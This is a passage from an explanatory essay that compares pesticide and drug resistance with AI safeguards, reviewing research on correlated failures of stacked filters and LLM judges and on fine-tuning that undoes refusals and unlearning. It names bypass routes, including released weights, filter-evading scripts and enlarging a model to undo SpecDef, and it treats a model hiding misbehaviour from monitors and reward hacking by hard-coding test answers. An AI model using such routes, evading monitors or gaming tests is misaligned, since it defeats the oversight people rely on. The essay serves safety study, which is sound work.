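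A third fungicide, benzovindiflupyr, did not fail within the ten cycles of the experiment, either alone or combined with prothioconazole, so the mixture did no better than its stronger ingredient. Ballu and colleagues think their mixtures probably selected for generalist resistance, partly because of the lower doses.

### Adding a control to one that has already failed

Resistance to one Bt toxin is already common in the western corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat maize roots. Farmers began planting maize with that toxin, Cry3Bb1, in 2003, and by 2009 researchers had found resistant rootworms in Iowa. Seed companies then combined Cry3Bb1 with a second toxin, Gpp34/Tpp35Ab1. Resistance to Cry3Bb1 also protects rootworms against two of the other three Bt toxins sold against them, so the four toxins offer much less variety than four unrelated ones would.

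McCulloch and Gassmann (2024), in *Applying a computer model to evaluate the evolution of resistance*, estimate from field studies that 10.4% of susceptible rootworms survive the first toxin and 11.8% survive the second. If the toxins act independently, 1.2% survive a crop that produces both, called a pyramid (0.104 × 0.118). Once rootworms fully resist the first toxin, 11.8% survive the pyramid, almost ten times as many. In the simulations, resistance to the pyramid evolved faster when resistance to Cry3Bb1 was already present, under every set of assumptions about inheritance and fitness costs.

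Companies later added a trait based on RNA interference, in which the plant makes RNA that switches off a gene the rootworm needs. This works differently from a Bt toxin, and there is no sign of strong cross-resistance between the two. But *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids*, an analysis of 998 measurements from 12 field studies, found that crops combining the two had more root damage and produced more adult beetles where rootworms already resisted the Bt toxins.

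The new trait's independence therefore wasn't enough to keep the combination effective, because the new trait had to provide most of the control by itself. It was also less effective at preventing root damage, which lowers the yield, than at reducing the number of adult beetles.

### Combination therapy and antibiotic cycling

The clearest successes of mixtures are in medicine. In the 1940s, tuberculosis patients treated with streptomycin alone often improved at first and then relapsed with resistant bacteria. Adding a second drug made such relapses much less common, and standard treatment now starts with four drugs. Single drugs also failed against HIV, but the three-drug combinations widely used since 1996 can suppress the virus for many years in patients who take them reliably.

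These treatments meet the three premises unusually well. Each of the main resistance mutations protects against one drug or a group of similar drugs, every drug in the combination is effective, and doctors can test for existing resistance before choosing. Full exposure does no harm here because a good combination stops nearly all the microbes from multiplying, whereas the insecticides in the last row of the table leave a tenth of the singly resistant insects alive to breed. If one drug has already failed or the patient takes the drugs irregularly, the combination may amount to treatment with a single drug, which is one of the main ways tuberculosis becomes resistant to several drugs.

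Hospitals have had less success changing antibiotics over time or between patients. *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing* describes a randomised trial in seven intensive care units in five European countries. Doctors changed the unit's first-choice antibiotic either every six weeks ("cycling") or with each new course of treatment ("mixing"). Neither policy changed the overall share of patients carrying resistant bacteria.

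*Evaluation of a Mixing versus a Cycling Strategy of Antibiotic Use*, a smaller study in one intensive care unit, compared 409 patients under mixing with 560 under cycling. Excluding cases from an unrelated outbreak, 19.3% of patients acquired resistant microbes under mixing and 15.4% under cycling, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

"Mixing" in these studies is a mosaic, in which different patients get different drugs and no patient has to take two together. The results are therefore not evidence against combination therapy. They suggest that once a hospital uses several antibiotics, the order in which patients receive them may matter little.

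### Stacking safeguards on a model

Refusal training, unlearning, output filters and access limits form a mixture when they all apply to the same request. An output filter is a separate program that checks an answer before the user sees it, and access limits control who may use a model or what data it can reach. A mosaic would give different customers differently protected versions of the model. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of harmful requests, independently of each other. If each protects a different version, someone who can try both versions gets 1.99% of harmful requests through, compared with 0.01% if both safeguards protect the same version.

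The second figure comes from multiplying the miss rates, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does this calculation separately for each kind of request, because a safeguard may have no effect on some kinds. In its example, an access limit stops 98% of attempts to retrieve data without permission but stops no other kind of request. A model with four safeguards may therefore have only one or two that work against any particular harm.

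A shared weakness can remove much of the benefit of combining filters. Suppose that two filters each miss 1% of harmful answers, and that half of these misses have a common cause, such as a language neither filter handles well. Both filters then miss the same 0.5% of answers. Their other misses coincide only by chance, in about 0.0025% of answers. Together the filters miss about 0.5% of harmful answers, fifty times the 0.01% they would miss if their errors were independent. Adding a third filter with the same weakness would still leave the figure at about 0.5%.

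Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about methods for making AI safe. Ten independent methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times, but if their failures always coincided, the rate would still be 10%. They checked seven methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, and tentatively concluded that many of these conditions are shared across methods. The analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often the methods would fail together in practice.

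### How often safeguards fail together

The best direct measurement comes from Yang (2026), *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, which tested safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of the action. The others were language models acting as judges. Of 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked, the rules missed 13.4%, and two of the judges, both versions of Anthropic's Claude, missed 10.5% each.

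| Pair | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured | Equivalent independent safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.1 |
| Two judges | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.3 |

The last column shows how many independent safeguards would produce the measured result. Yang calculates it as

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

where *P* is the share of actions that every safeguard missed and *g* is the geometric mean of their individual miss rates. For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3. In more concrete terms, one judge missed 59 of the dangerous actions. The rules caught 52 of these, while the second judge caught only 30, although it was more accurate than the rules on its own.

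The two judges behave almost exactly like the filters in the example above, sharing half their misses. Using judges from different companies helped little. When a judge from a third company was paired with each of the others, each pair was equivalent to at most 1.4 independent safeguards.

Improving one safeguard doesn't necessarily improve the combination either. Adding rules for cloud computing reduced the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions referred to a human as misses. But when combined with any three judges, the improved rules let through the same actions as before, because the judges had already caught the additional actions the new rules caught.

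The near-perfect result for rules and a judge came from a test in which nobody was adapting their actions to get past the safeguards. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them. The rules also missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set of cases they weren't designed for. Yang detected no overlap beyond chance between the rules and the judges, but had too little data to establish that they were independent.

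Tests against a determined opponent are less encouraging. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that seven safeguards around one language model were far from independent, mostly because some harmful requests were more likely than others to get past all of them. Stacking the safeguards also increased mistaken refusals. Together, the seven refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% predicted from testing them separately.

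Larger panels of language models have the same problem. If *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

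The overlap in models' errors varies with the subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models tested got the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems wrong, but that each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one model. A developer therefore can't measure the overlap on one kind of request and assume it will be the same on another.

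Better models also won't necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

### Combining suppressions that later training can undo

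These measurements show how often safeguards miss the same request, but their combined durability depends on whether the same further training undoes them. Refusal training and unlearning both work by changing the model's weights, so a single course of fine-tuning acts on both. Suppose it takes 50 updates to undo the refusals and 200 to undo the unlearning. If the same updates undo both at once, the combination lasts about 200 updates, no longer than unlearning alone. Fine-tuning would then be the closest equivalent in models to generalist resistance.

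The evidence for this is suggestive. Harmless training has undone refusals in some experiments and brought back unlearned facts in others, but these experiments used different models and data. A direct test would give the same further training to four copies of a model, one with refusal training, one with unlearning, one with both and one with neither. If suppression lasted much longer in the copy with both than in either copy with only one, each method would be helping the other's effect to last.

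The nearest existing result is Glarou and Jaggi's work on medical knowledge. Combined with filtering of the training data, unlearning after pretraining delayed recovery far less than suppression during pretraining did, so the benefit of combining controls depends heavily on which ones are used. Unlearning could also be combined with convergence-rate control, which is meant to slow later training.

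An output filter that runs on the developer's own computers is more independent, because fine-tuning the model doesn't change the filter. If a customer accidentally weakens the model's refusals, the filter still checks its answers. The developer loses this protection if it releases the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter or the access limits. Someone who obtains the weights can therefore avoid several safeguards at once, just as a single enzyme can make a weed resistant to several herbicides.

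Other generalist mechanisms wouldn't involve the weights. The *Data Governance* book gives the example of Telugu written in another script, which input and output filters may both fail to read. A model that learned to hide its misbehaviour could likewise defeat several monitors. The developer can also be the cause. Dung and Mai include unwillingness to pay for safety among their shared conditions for failure, and a company short of money or time may drop several safeguards together.

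Redundant kill has a closer counterpart when reinforcement learning penalises a behaviour that either of two detectors can catch. In the earlier example, the deduction is 0.5 and β = 0.25. Assume that both detectors always catch the original form of the behaviour. If each detector makes its own deduction, the ratio of a form that escapes one of them to the original grows by a factor of exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, with each update. If there is only one deduction whether one detector fires or both, and the second detector still catches the new form 90% of the time, the factor is only exp(0.05/0.25), or about 1.2. In this idealised calculation, a single deduction removes most of the reward for escaping one detector, so long as the other works well. Nobody has yet shown this in a real training run.

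The rootworm evidence also applies to stacked safeguards, because a strong new control can hide the failure of an old one. Suppose a model's refusals and an output filter each miss 1% of harmful requests independently, and an update raises the refusals' miss rate to 60%, about the rate Guo and colleagues saw after harmless fine-tuning. The combined miss rate rises from 0.01% to 0.6%. A test of 100 harmful requests would still find no failures more than half the time, so the developer has to test the refusals with the filter switched off to notice the change.

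## What recovery costs, and whether it reverses

A fitness cost is the disadvantage that resistance brings when the drug or pesticide is absent. A bacterium that pumps out an antibiotic uses energy to do so, and bacteria without the pump may outgrow it once patients stop taking the drug. If resistance carries this disadvantage, it should fade after treatment stops, and doctors or farmers could eventually use the same drug or pesticide again. AI developers would like to know whether a suppressed behaviour that has come back will fade in the same way.

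Resistance declines much faster when its fitness cost is high. With a cost *c* and no control, the odds of resistance are multiplied by 1 − *c* each generation. At a cost of 20%, resistance falls from 90% of the population to 10% in about 20 generations. At 1%, the same fall takes about 440 generations, and without a cost it never happens.

### Costs in Bt crops

Most resistance to Bt toxins comes from mutations that damage the gut proteins the toxins attach to. This damage usually harms the insect in other ways, and researchers measure the harm by comparing resistant and susceptible insects raised on food without the toxin. If the resistant insects score 0.90 on survival, 0.95 on weight and 0.80 on development speed, relative to susceptible ones, their fitness is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.68, a fitness cost of about 32%.

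*Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* combines 66 studies of nine pest species. The average fitness cost of resistance was 14% where the pest had evolved practical resistance and 30% where it had not, as we would expect if these costs slow resistance down. But the evidence is thin, because the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*P* = 0.054). The 30% figure also leaves out the sugarcane borer, in which resistant insects often seemed fitter than susceptible ones, probably because the laboratory strains were inbred. Including that species lowers the figure to 21%, and the difference could then easily be due to chance.

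The evidence is better for incomplete resistance, where resistant insects survive on the Bt crop but do worse than on ordinary plants. Resistant insects survived 76% as well on Bt plants as on ordinary ones where practical resistance had evolved, but only 43% as well elsewhere.

In simulations with a 5% refuge and recessive resistance, resistance took 91 generations to evolve when the survival ratio was 76% and the fitness cost was 14%. Lowering the survival ratio to 43% delayed resistance to 159 generations, but raising the cost to 30% delayed it only to 92. The cost fell only on insects with two copies of the resistance allele, which are very few while resistance is rare, and it matters most on refuge plants, which lack the toxin. With a 60% refuge, partly dominant resistance and a survival ratio of 43%, the same increase in cost delayed resistance from 100 generations to more than 400.

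### How resistance loses its cost

Further mutations can reduce the harm that resistance does to an organism without removing the resistance. Biologists call this compensatory evolution. Trimethoprim, an antibiotic for urinary infections, blocks an enzyme that bacteria need. Resistant mutants bred in laboratories often have a version of the enzyme that resists the drug but works less well. Resistant bacteria from patients seem to have acquired additional mutations that restore the enzyme's efficiency.

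Selection favours these additional mutations whether or not the drug is present, because they help resistant bacteria grow. If they reduce the fitness disadvantage of resistance from 20% to 1%, a decline in resistance that would have taken 20 generations takes 440. The longer resistance has been common, the more time bacteria have had to acquire these mutations, so withdrawing a drug from use early should work better than withdrawing it late.

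### What happened when countries cut antibiotic use

Health authorities have tested the idea on a large scale by cutting the use of particular drugs. *Drug resistance reversal* (Pennings, 2026) reviews the results but deliberately focuses on successes, so the table below doesn't show how often such efforts succeed.

| Place and drug | Change in use | Change in resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, sulphonamides | Down 98%, 1991 to 1999 | 39.7% in 1991, 46.0% in 1999, 45.5% in 2004 |
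| Kronoberg, Sweden, trimethoprim | Down 85%, 2004 to 2006 | Slightly down |
| Finland, macrolides | Down about 42%, 1991 to 1992 | 19% in 1993, 8.6% in 1996 |
| Denmark, avoparcin in chickens | Ban in 1995 | About 75% to under 5% in a few years |
| Vietnam, piperaquine for malaria | Replaced as first choice in 2020 | Over 80% to near zero in 18 months |

The British cut was the largest of the three reductions in prescribing, and resistance did not fall at all. *Persistence of sulphonamide resistance in Escherichia coli in the UK* (Enne, 2001) reports that sulphonamide prescriptions fell from 320,000 a year to 7,000, while resistance at a London hospital stayed high. The main reason seems to be genetic linkage. One of the resistance genes sat on plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and some of these also carried genes for resistance to other drugs. Prescribing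 those drugs therefore still selected for sulphonamide resistance. *Resistance among Escherichia coli to sulphonamides and other antimicrobials* (Bean, Livermore and colleagues, 2005) found no improvement in the hospital's samples five years on, although resistance to two other little-used antibiotics had declined.

As an experiment, Kronoberg cut trimethoprim use for two years. Resistance decreased slightly there and increased slightly in a neighbouring county that had not cut its use. In *Molecular Characterisation of Trimethoprim Resistance in Escherichia coli and Klebsiella pneumoniae*, Brolund, Sundqvist and colleagues (2010) examined 320 resistant *E. coli* samples from before, during and near the end of the experiment, and found no major shift in which resistance genes they carried. In laboratory tests, the resistance had reduced the bacteria's fitness only slightly, which helps explain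 why it persisted. Genetic linkage to other resistances probably contributed too, since 78% of the resistant samples also resisted ampicillin.

Finland had a much better result from a smaller cut. Doctors there reduced their use of macrolides after resistance rose among group A streptococci, which cause throat infections (Seppälä, Klaukka and colleagues, 1997, *The effect of changes in the consumption of macrolide antibiotics*). Daily doses per 1,000 people fell from 2.4 to 1.4, and resistance more than halved within three years of its peak. There was no comparable country without such a cut to serve as a control, so other changes in the bacteria may have contributed. But Pennings reports a similar pattern with quinolones, another class of antibiotics. Between 2011 and 2021, 16 European countries cut their quinolone use, and resistance in *E. coli* fell in 15 of them.

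Even when resistance is a disadvantage once treatment stops, it can't disappear unless there are susceptible competitors to replace it. After Malawi stopped using chloroquine in 1993, malaria parasites susceptible to the drug returned because some had survived and spread again. In people with HIV, resistance that evolved during long treatment sometimes persists for weeks after they stop the drug, until the right reverse mutation or an older, susceptible virus appears.

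### What later training does to the behaviour

A bacterium's resistance can be costly because of its own biology, but an unwanted behaviour in a model has no comparable running cost. Whether it has an advantage or a disadvantage depends on the later training. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* gives a formula for one small update:

Δ*S* ≈ −η ∇*S* · *g*

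*S* is a score for how strongly the model shows the behaviour, η is the learning rate, and ∇*S* is the direction of change in the weights that raises *S* fastest. The later training's loss has gradient *g*, and the update moves the weights along −*g*. The behaviour therefore strengthens if the update points partly along ∇*S*, weakens if it points partly against ∇*S*, and stays the same if the two are at right angles.

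**When the objective rewards the behaviour**, suppression should erode quickly. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for code that passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise, and after suppression it still cheats on 2% of tasks by writing in the answers the tests expect. Cheating always passes the tests, so if honest code passes 60% of the time, cheating has an average advantage of 0.4. With β = 0.25 in the idealised update used earlier, the odds of cheating grow about fivefold with each update, and the cheating rate exceeds 50% on the third. If honest code passes 99% of the time, reaching 50% takes about 97 updates. Suppression of coding shortcuts should therefore erode fastest on tasks the model can't yet solve honestly, which developers could check in their own training runs.

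Supervised training on the unwanted answers rewards them even more directly. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how fast Llama-3.1-8B could regain hazardous biology knowledge after each of nine methods had suppressed it. The speed again depended heavily on the settings. At the highest learning rate, all nine versions were back above 60% accuracy after an average of 20 to 66 updates. At a rate 30 times lower, seven of the nine had not reached 60% after 510 updates.

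**When the training objective neither rewards nor penalises the behaviour**, we would expect little change, but the evidence is mixed. In He and colleagues' tests on gpt-oss-20b, after ordinary supervised suppression, an example of cheating restored on average about 17 times as much of the behaviour as an unrelated maths or programming problem. But in Guo and colleagues' Llama model, training on just 100 harmless instructions removed most of the refusals.

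The formula may explain why harmless data can do so much damage. Training on data unrelated to a behaviour may still move the weights in a direction that affects it. Every example in that harmless dataset shows a model doing what the user asked, so training on it could strengthen compliance in general. Checking whether the data mention the behaviour is therefore a poor way to predict their effect on it. A developer could instead estimate ∇*S* · *g* on a sample before training, although the estimate would hold only for small updates near the starting point.

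**When the objective penalises the behaviour**, the behaviour should decline, and it can do so quickly. Ten examples of refusal repaired the same Llama model. But the decline may be incomplete, as it was for the counselling model's most common habits.

### Slowing all further training

If recovery has no natural cost, a developer could try to create one. In 2023, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models", which would be difficult to adapt to harmful uses. Later researchers have tried to make the weights themselves hard to train.

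Convergence-rate control, which Rosati and colleagues study, changes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Sharp curvature in one direction limits the learning rate for the whole model, because a larger step would overshoot and increase the loss. If a model has two weights and the curvature is 1 for both, a learning rate of 1 brings both to their best values in a single update. If the first weight's curvature is 10,000 instead, the learning rate has to fall to about 0.0001. Each update then corrects only a ten-thousandth of the remaining error in the second weight, so halving that error takes about 6,900 updates.

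For the fastest general method that uses only gradients, the standard guarantee is that the loss comes within ε of its minimum after

*k* ≥ √(2*Ld*²/ε) − 1

updates, where *L* is the largest curvature and *d* is the distance the weights have to travel. Multiplying the curvature by 100 multiplies this number by ten. Rosati and colleagues prove that a developer can force *L* above any chosen level by enlarging certain weights, and they offset the change elsewhere so that the model's answers stay the same. The formula covers the hardest loss surfaces with a given curvature, so it doesn't prove that every attempt at retraining will take that long.

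Their method, SpecDef, takes under 15 seconds to apply to gpt-oss-20b and changed scores on standard tests by about one point at most. They also applied it to a Llama model that had unlearned hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, retraining brought the model back above 60% accuracy within 120 updates at every learning rate tested. When SpecDef had enlarged the relevant weights by a factor of 10,000, retraining broke the model within about ten updates and accuracy stayed near 20%. Like Henderson and colleagues, they count this collapse as a success for the defence. The theory describes slow retraining, but in these experiments retraining failed outright.

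Enlarging a model's weights too little can make harmful behaviour easier to restore. In a test of harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, the ordinary model took 293 updates to pass the threshold for harmful answers. With the weights enlarged only 1,000-fold, it took an average of 33 updates, although at least one of the three runs damaged the model. Moderate curvature gives larger gradients, which some training methods can use.

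Rosati and colleagues also prove that someone who knows about the defence can undo it by making the model larger. The extra size needed grows slowly as the defence gets stronger. SpecDef had already more than doubled the size of a model with 360 million weights. Undoing it took about four times as many weights again at one setting, and ten times as many when the defence was 100 times stronger. Each update then took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. They show that a broad class of methods that work by slowing convergence has the same weakness, and conclude that such methods can't provide security against a capable opponent.

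Rosati and colleagues see a use for SpecDef against accidents, such as a customer removing safeguards without meaning to. But SpecDef also blocks the harmless training that most people who fine-tune open-weight models want to do, so it would suit only a model that nobody needs to adapt. The researchers suggest that future versions might restrict the effect to particular kinds of data.

### Closing the paths to one ability

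Gradient Sealing is meant to keep a model from learning one forbidden subject while still allowing other training. Many units in a language model pass their input through a curve that is nearly flat for very negative values. During training, the update to a unit's weights is proportional to the curve's slope at that input. In Llama and Qwen models, the slope is 0.5 at an input of 0 but only about 0.05 in magnitude at −4, so a unit pushed far enough into the flat region learns very little.

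The developer first trains a disposable copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden material and notes which units become more active. The developer then returns to the original model and trains it to push those units towards the flat region whenever the forbidden subject comes up. Other terms in the loss suppress forbidden answers and preserve normal ones.

After 125 updates of later training, the protected model's accuracy on hazardous biology was 34.1%, compared with 65.4% for the unprotected one. Representation misdirection, the older unlearning method, scored 34.8% in the same test, so most of that gap isn't specific to sealing. In Rosati and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model suppressed by that older method recovered to above 60% in about 40 updates at a similar learning rate. The models and probably the training data differed, but the comparison suggests the later training in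 the Gradient Sealing tests was fairly gentle.

Another set of tests used facts about invented authors that the models had never learned. The score is the share of each answer, counting back from its end, that the model predicts correctly. For the smallest Llama model, sealing lowered the highest score that later training reached without much general damage, from 50.1% to 27.9%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model tested, sealing gave no protection when the later training used different facts about the same authors. After five passes through the data, the sealed model scored 92.9% and the unsealed one 90.9%. When the developer had sealed the model using the same facts as the later training, it scored 45.1%, so the method may depend on guessing the later data closely.

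Further training also reopens the paths. In a single run on Qwen3.5-2B, sealing reduced the average slope of the selected units from 0.400 to 0.308. Ten passes through the forbidden data raised it back to 0.374, reversing about 70% of the reduction. This is the closest these experiments come to compensatory evolution, because the training that restores an ability also weakens the obstacle to it.

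Harmless training weakened the protection less. After two passes through economics material, the protected model had almost the same loss as an unprotected one, so it could still learn. Ten passes through the forbidden facts then raised its score to 5.1%, compared with 6.5% for an unprotected model given the same economics training. In this case the protection survived training that neither rewarded nor penalised the suppressed behaviour, though a gap of 1.4 points in one run is weak evidence.

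### Whether a recovered behaviour fades

A recovered behaviour probably doesn't fade by itself. Bacteria continue to compete after the drug is gone, but a model's weights stop changing when training stops.

A recovered behaviour can fade only through further training. The closest thing training has to a built-in cause of fading is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. With the settings from the economics experiment, weight decay shrinks the weights by one part in ten million per update, so they would take about a million updates to lose a tenth of their size. It shrinks the weights behind good behaviour just as fast.

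Unrelated training raised cheating in the suppressed versions of gpt-oss-20b, but nearly eliminated it in one version of Qwen3-4B where suppression had failed. Further training may undo whatever a model learned last. The Qwen model had recently learned to cheat from a small set of examples, whereas gpt-oss-20b cheated fairly often before anyone taught it to, and its suppressed versions drifted back towards that rate. If this explanation is right, a habit from a brief fine-tuning may well fade, while an ability from pretraining that suppression had only masked will not. Even a faded habit may return easily, since Huang and colleagues found that models relearned reversed behaviour faster if the original training had been longer.

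An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would suppress a behaviour in a model, restore it in half of the copies with a short course of targeted training, and then train all the copies on the same unrelated material. If the behaviour declined in the restored copies and stayed rare in the others, recovery would carry something like a fitness cost. If both groups moved towards the original model's rate, the unrelated training would be weakening the effects of both suppression and restoration. The test would need several unrelated datasets, because any one of them might affect the behaviour directly. Researchers could then repeat the targeted training, using a model that had never shown the behaviour as a control, to see whether a behaviour that seemed to have faded still returned quickly.

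## Preventing a behaviour compared with suppressing it afterwards

Microbes have evolved resistance to most drugs, often within a few years, but resistance to vaccines is rare. Six years after penicillin came into use, most *Staphylococcus aureus* samples from British hospitals were resistant to it. The smallpox vaccine still worked nearly two centuries after its introduction, when the disease disappeared. Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, looked for a general explanation. They knew of resistance to only three human vaccines, against hepatitis B, pneumococcus and whooping cough, and all three still brought large health benefits. They treated influenza separately, because the virus changes whether or not anyone is vaccinated.

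The influenza and herpes viruses evolved resistance to drugs within a few years of the drugs' approval, while several vaccines against bacteria have stayed effective, so the type of microbe can't explain the difference between drugs and vaccines.

### Early action and many targets

Kennedy and Read's explanation is based on timing and the number of targets. Doctors usually give a drug after symptoms appear, by which time the microbes have multiplied enormously and some already carry mutations that help them survive it. A vaccine prepares the immune system in advance, so it can act while the microbes are few. In rodents, vaccination cut the peak number of tuberculosis bacteria by a factor of 100 to 100,000.

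A drug often blocks one step in a microbe's chemistry, but a vaccine trains the immune system to attack many parts of the microbe. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person has around 100 different antibodies against the tetanus toxin, so for the microbe, escaping them all is like escaping a mixture of many drugs.

Both differences reduce the number of resistant variants, and their effects multiply. Suppose that one microbe in 100 million has a mutation that makes it resistant to a drug. An infection of ten billion microbes contains about 100 resistant ones when treatment starts. If early action keeps the infection to ten million, the expected number is 0.1, so about nine infections in ten contain none. If resistance takes two independent mutations, each this rare, a microbe with both is present in only about one in a million of the large infections and one in a billion of the small ones.

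Early action also makes slight resistance less useful to a microbe. Patients are often infectious before they start a drug, so a microbe that survives a day or two longer can reach more people. In a vaccinated person, the microbes may never become numerous enough to spread, in which case surviving slightly longer doesn't help them spread. People also make different antibodies in response to the same vaccine, so a variant that escapes one person's immune system may not escape the next person's.

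Some of the best evidence comes from changing one factor at a time. The drug zidovudine, used alone, routinely leads to resistance in people who already have HIV, but when health workers took it just after exposure to the virus, it cut their risk of infection by about 80%. The measles and polio viruses can escape single antibodies in the laboratory, but vaccines against them have remained effective for decades. However, treating healthy people early can help any resistant microbes already in circulation to spread.

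Kennedy and Read argue that the vaccines microbes did escape each lacked at least one of the two advantages. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, kept birds healthy without stopping the virus from multiplying and spreading, and the virus evolved to escape two generations of vaccine. In farmed salmon and trout, a single mutation could let the bacterium *Yersinia ruckeri* escape many immune responses at once. Protection against hepatitis B depends almost entirely on one site of nine amino acids, and single mutations there can defeat it. A pneumococcus strain escaped by taking in DNA from a strain the vaccine didn't cover, which changed several targets together. The newer whooping cough vaccines contain few targets and may not prevent infection, and strains that lack one of those targets have become more common.

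Explaining known failures is easier than predicting them, and a stricter test would also count the vaccines that lacked an advantage and lasted anyway. The comparison may also be biased towards vaccines, because researchers have had most success against microbes that change little. HIV and malaria are so variable that vaccines against them have been very hard to develop.

### The equivalent claim for models

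The equivalent claim for models is that an ability is harder to train into a model that never learned it than to restore in one where training has suppressed it. Stephen Casper, who co-authored the best-known study, made a strong version of this claim in a University of Oxford (2025) announcement. He said that because the researchers had removed the knowledge from the start, their model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

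Kennedy and Read's reasons apply only partly to AI models. Vaccines limit the variants available for selection, but someone who fine-tunes a model on examples of a behaviour supplies the variant directly. Prevention can then help only if the model is slow to learn from those examples. A vaccinated person also has defences ready for the microbe. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data gives a model no such defences, so a filtered model is more like a person who has never been exposed to the disease.

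### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on unfiltered text and some on text without material related to biological weapons. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two key terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. In a weaker version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and put the harmless ones back, so that stage lost only about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

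The standard test for the missing knowledge has four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in this format, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

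The researchers then trained the models on the forbidden subject for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens of text. The filtered models resisted this better than models with the best existing safeguards. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. That method trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up.

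This is a large improvement, but 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training, and each run took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good training data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power, since the documents and questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce. Nobody knows how much having worse data would slow an attacker down.

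Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied abstract. The harm may be limited when the information is easy to find, because a person could read it without a model's help. A model that can search the web and combine many documents might still help the user.

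The researchers also tried a more active form of prevention, mixing false information about biology into the final stage of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess the answers.

Filtering training data may not work for behaviour in general. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such family of models and found that filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to hostile fine-tuning. They tentatively suggest that technical knowledge depends on precise facts from a few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, needs no particular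 facts. If so, the case for prevention is much stronger for knowledge than for the refusals and habits that most suppression training deals with.

### Whether missing knowledge is slow to learn

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the idea that removing information makes a model slow to learn. They argue that information describes what can be read from a model's current weights or outputs, while recovery time depends on how the weights respond to training.

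In their simplest examples, two models always output 0, which contains no information about the correct answer, but only one of them can recover through training. Each model has two weights and outputs *a* × *b* × *x*, where *x* is either 1 or −1 and the correct answer is *x*. If *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, one update with a step size of 1 raises *a* to 1, and the model is then always right. If both weights are 0, the model never recovers, because the slope of the loss for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so neither changes.

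The same applies to filtered models. Filtering can guarantee that a model has learned nothing from the excluded documents, but the remaining documents, such as those on ordinary biology, may still give it most of what it needs to learn the excluded subject quickly.

Rosati and colleagues then tested the *Deep Ignorance* models. They rewrote the weights of some copies without changing any output, as with the scrubbed model described earlier. They trained each model for 293 updates on questions from the hazardous biology test, holding back 100 questions. The figures come from three runs.

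| Model | Updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn quickly | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

After its weights were rewritten, the filtered model learned the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights made it learn more slowly than the filtered model, although it had been trained on all the hazardous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the weights happened to be written.

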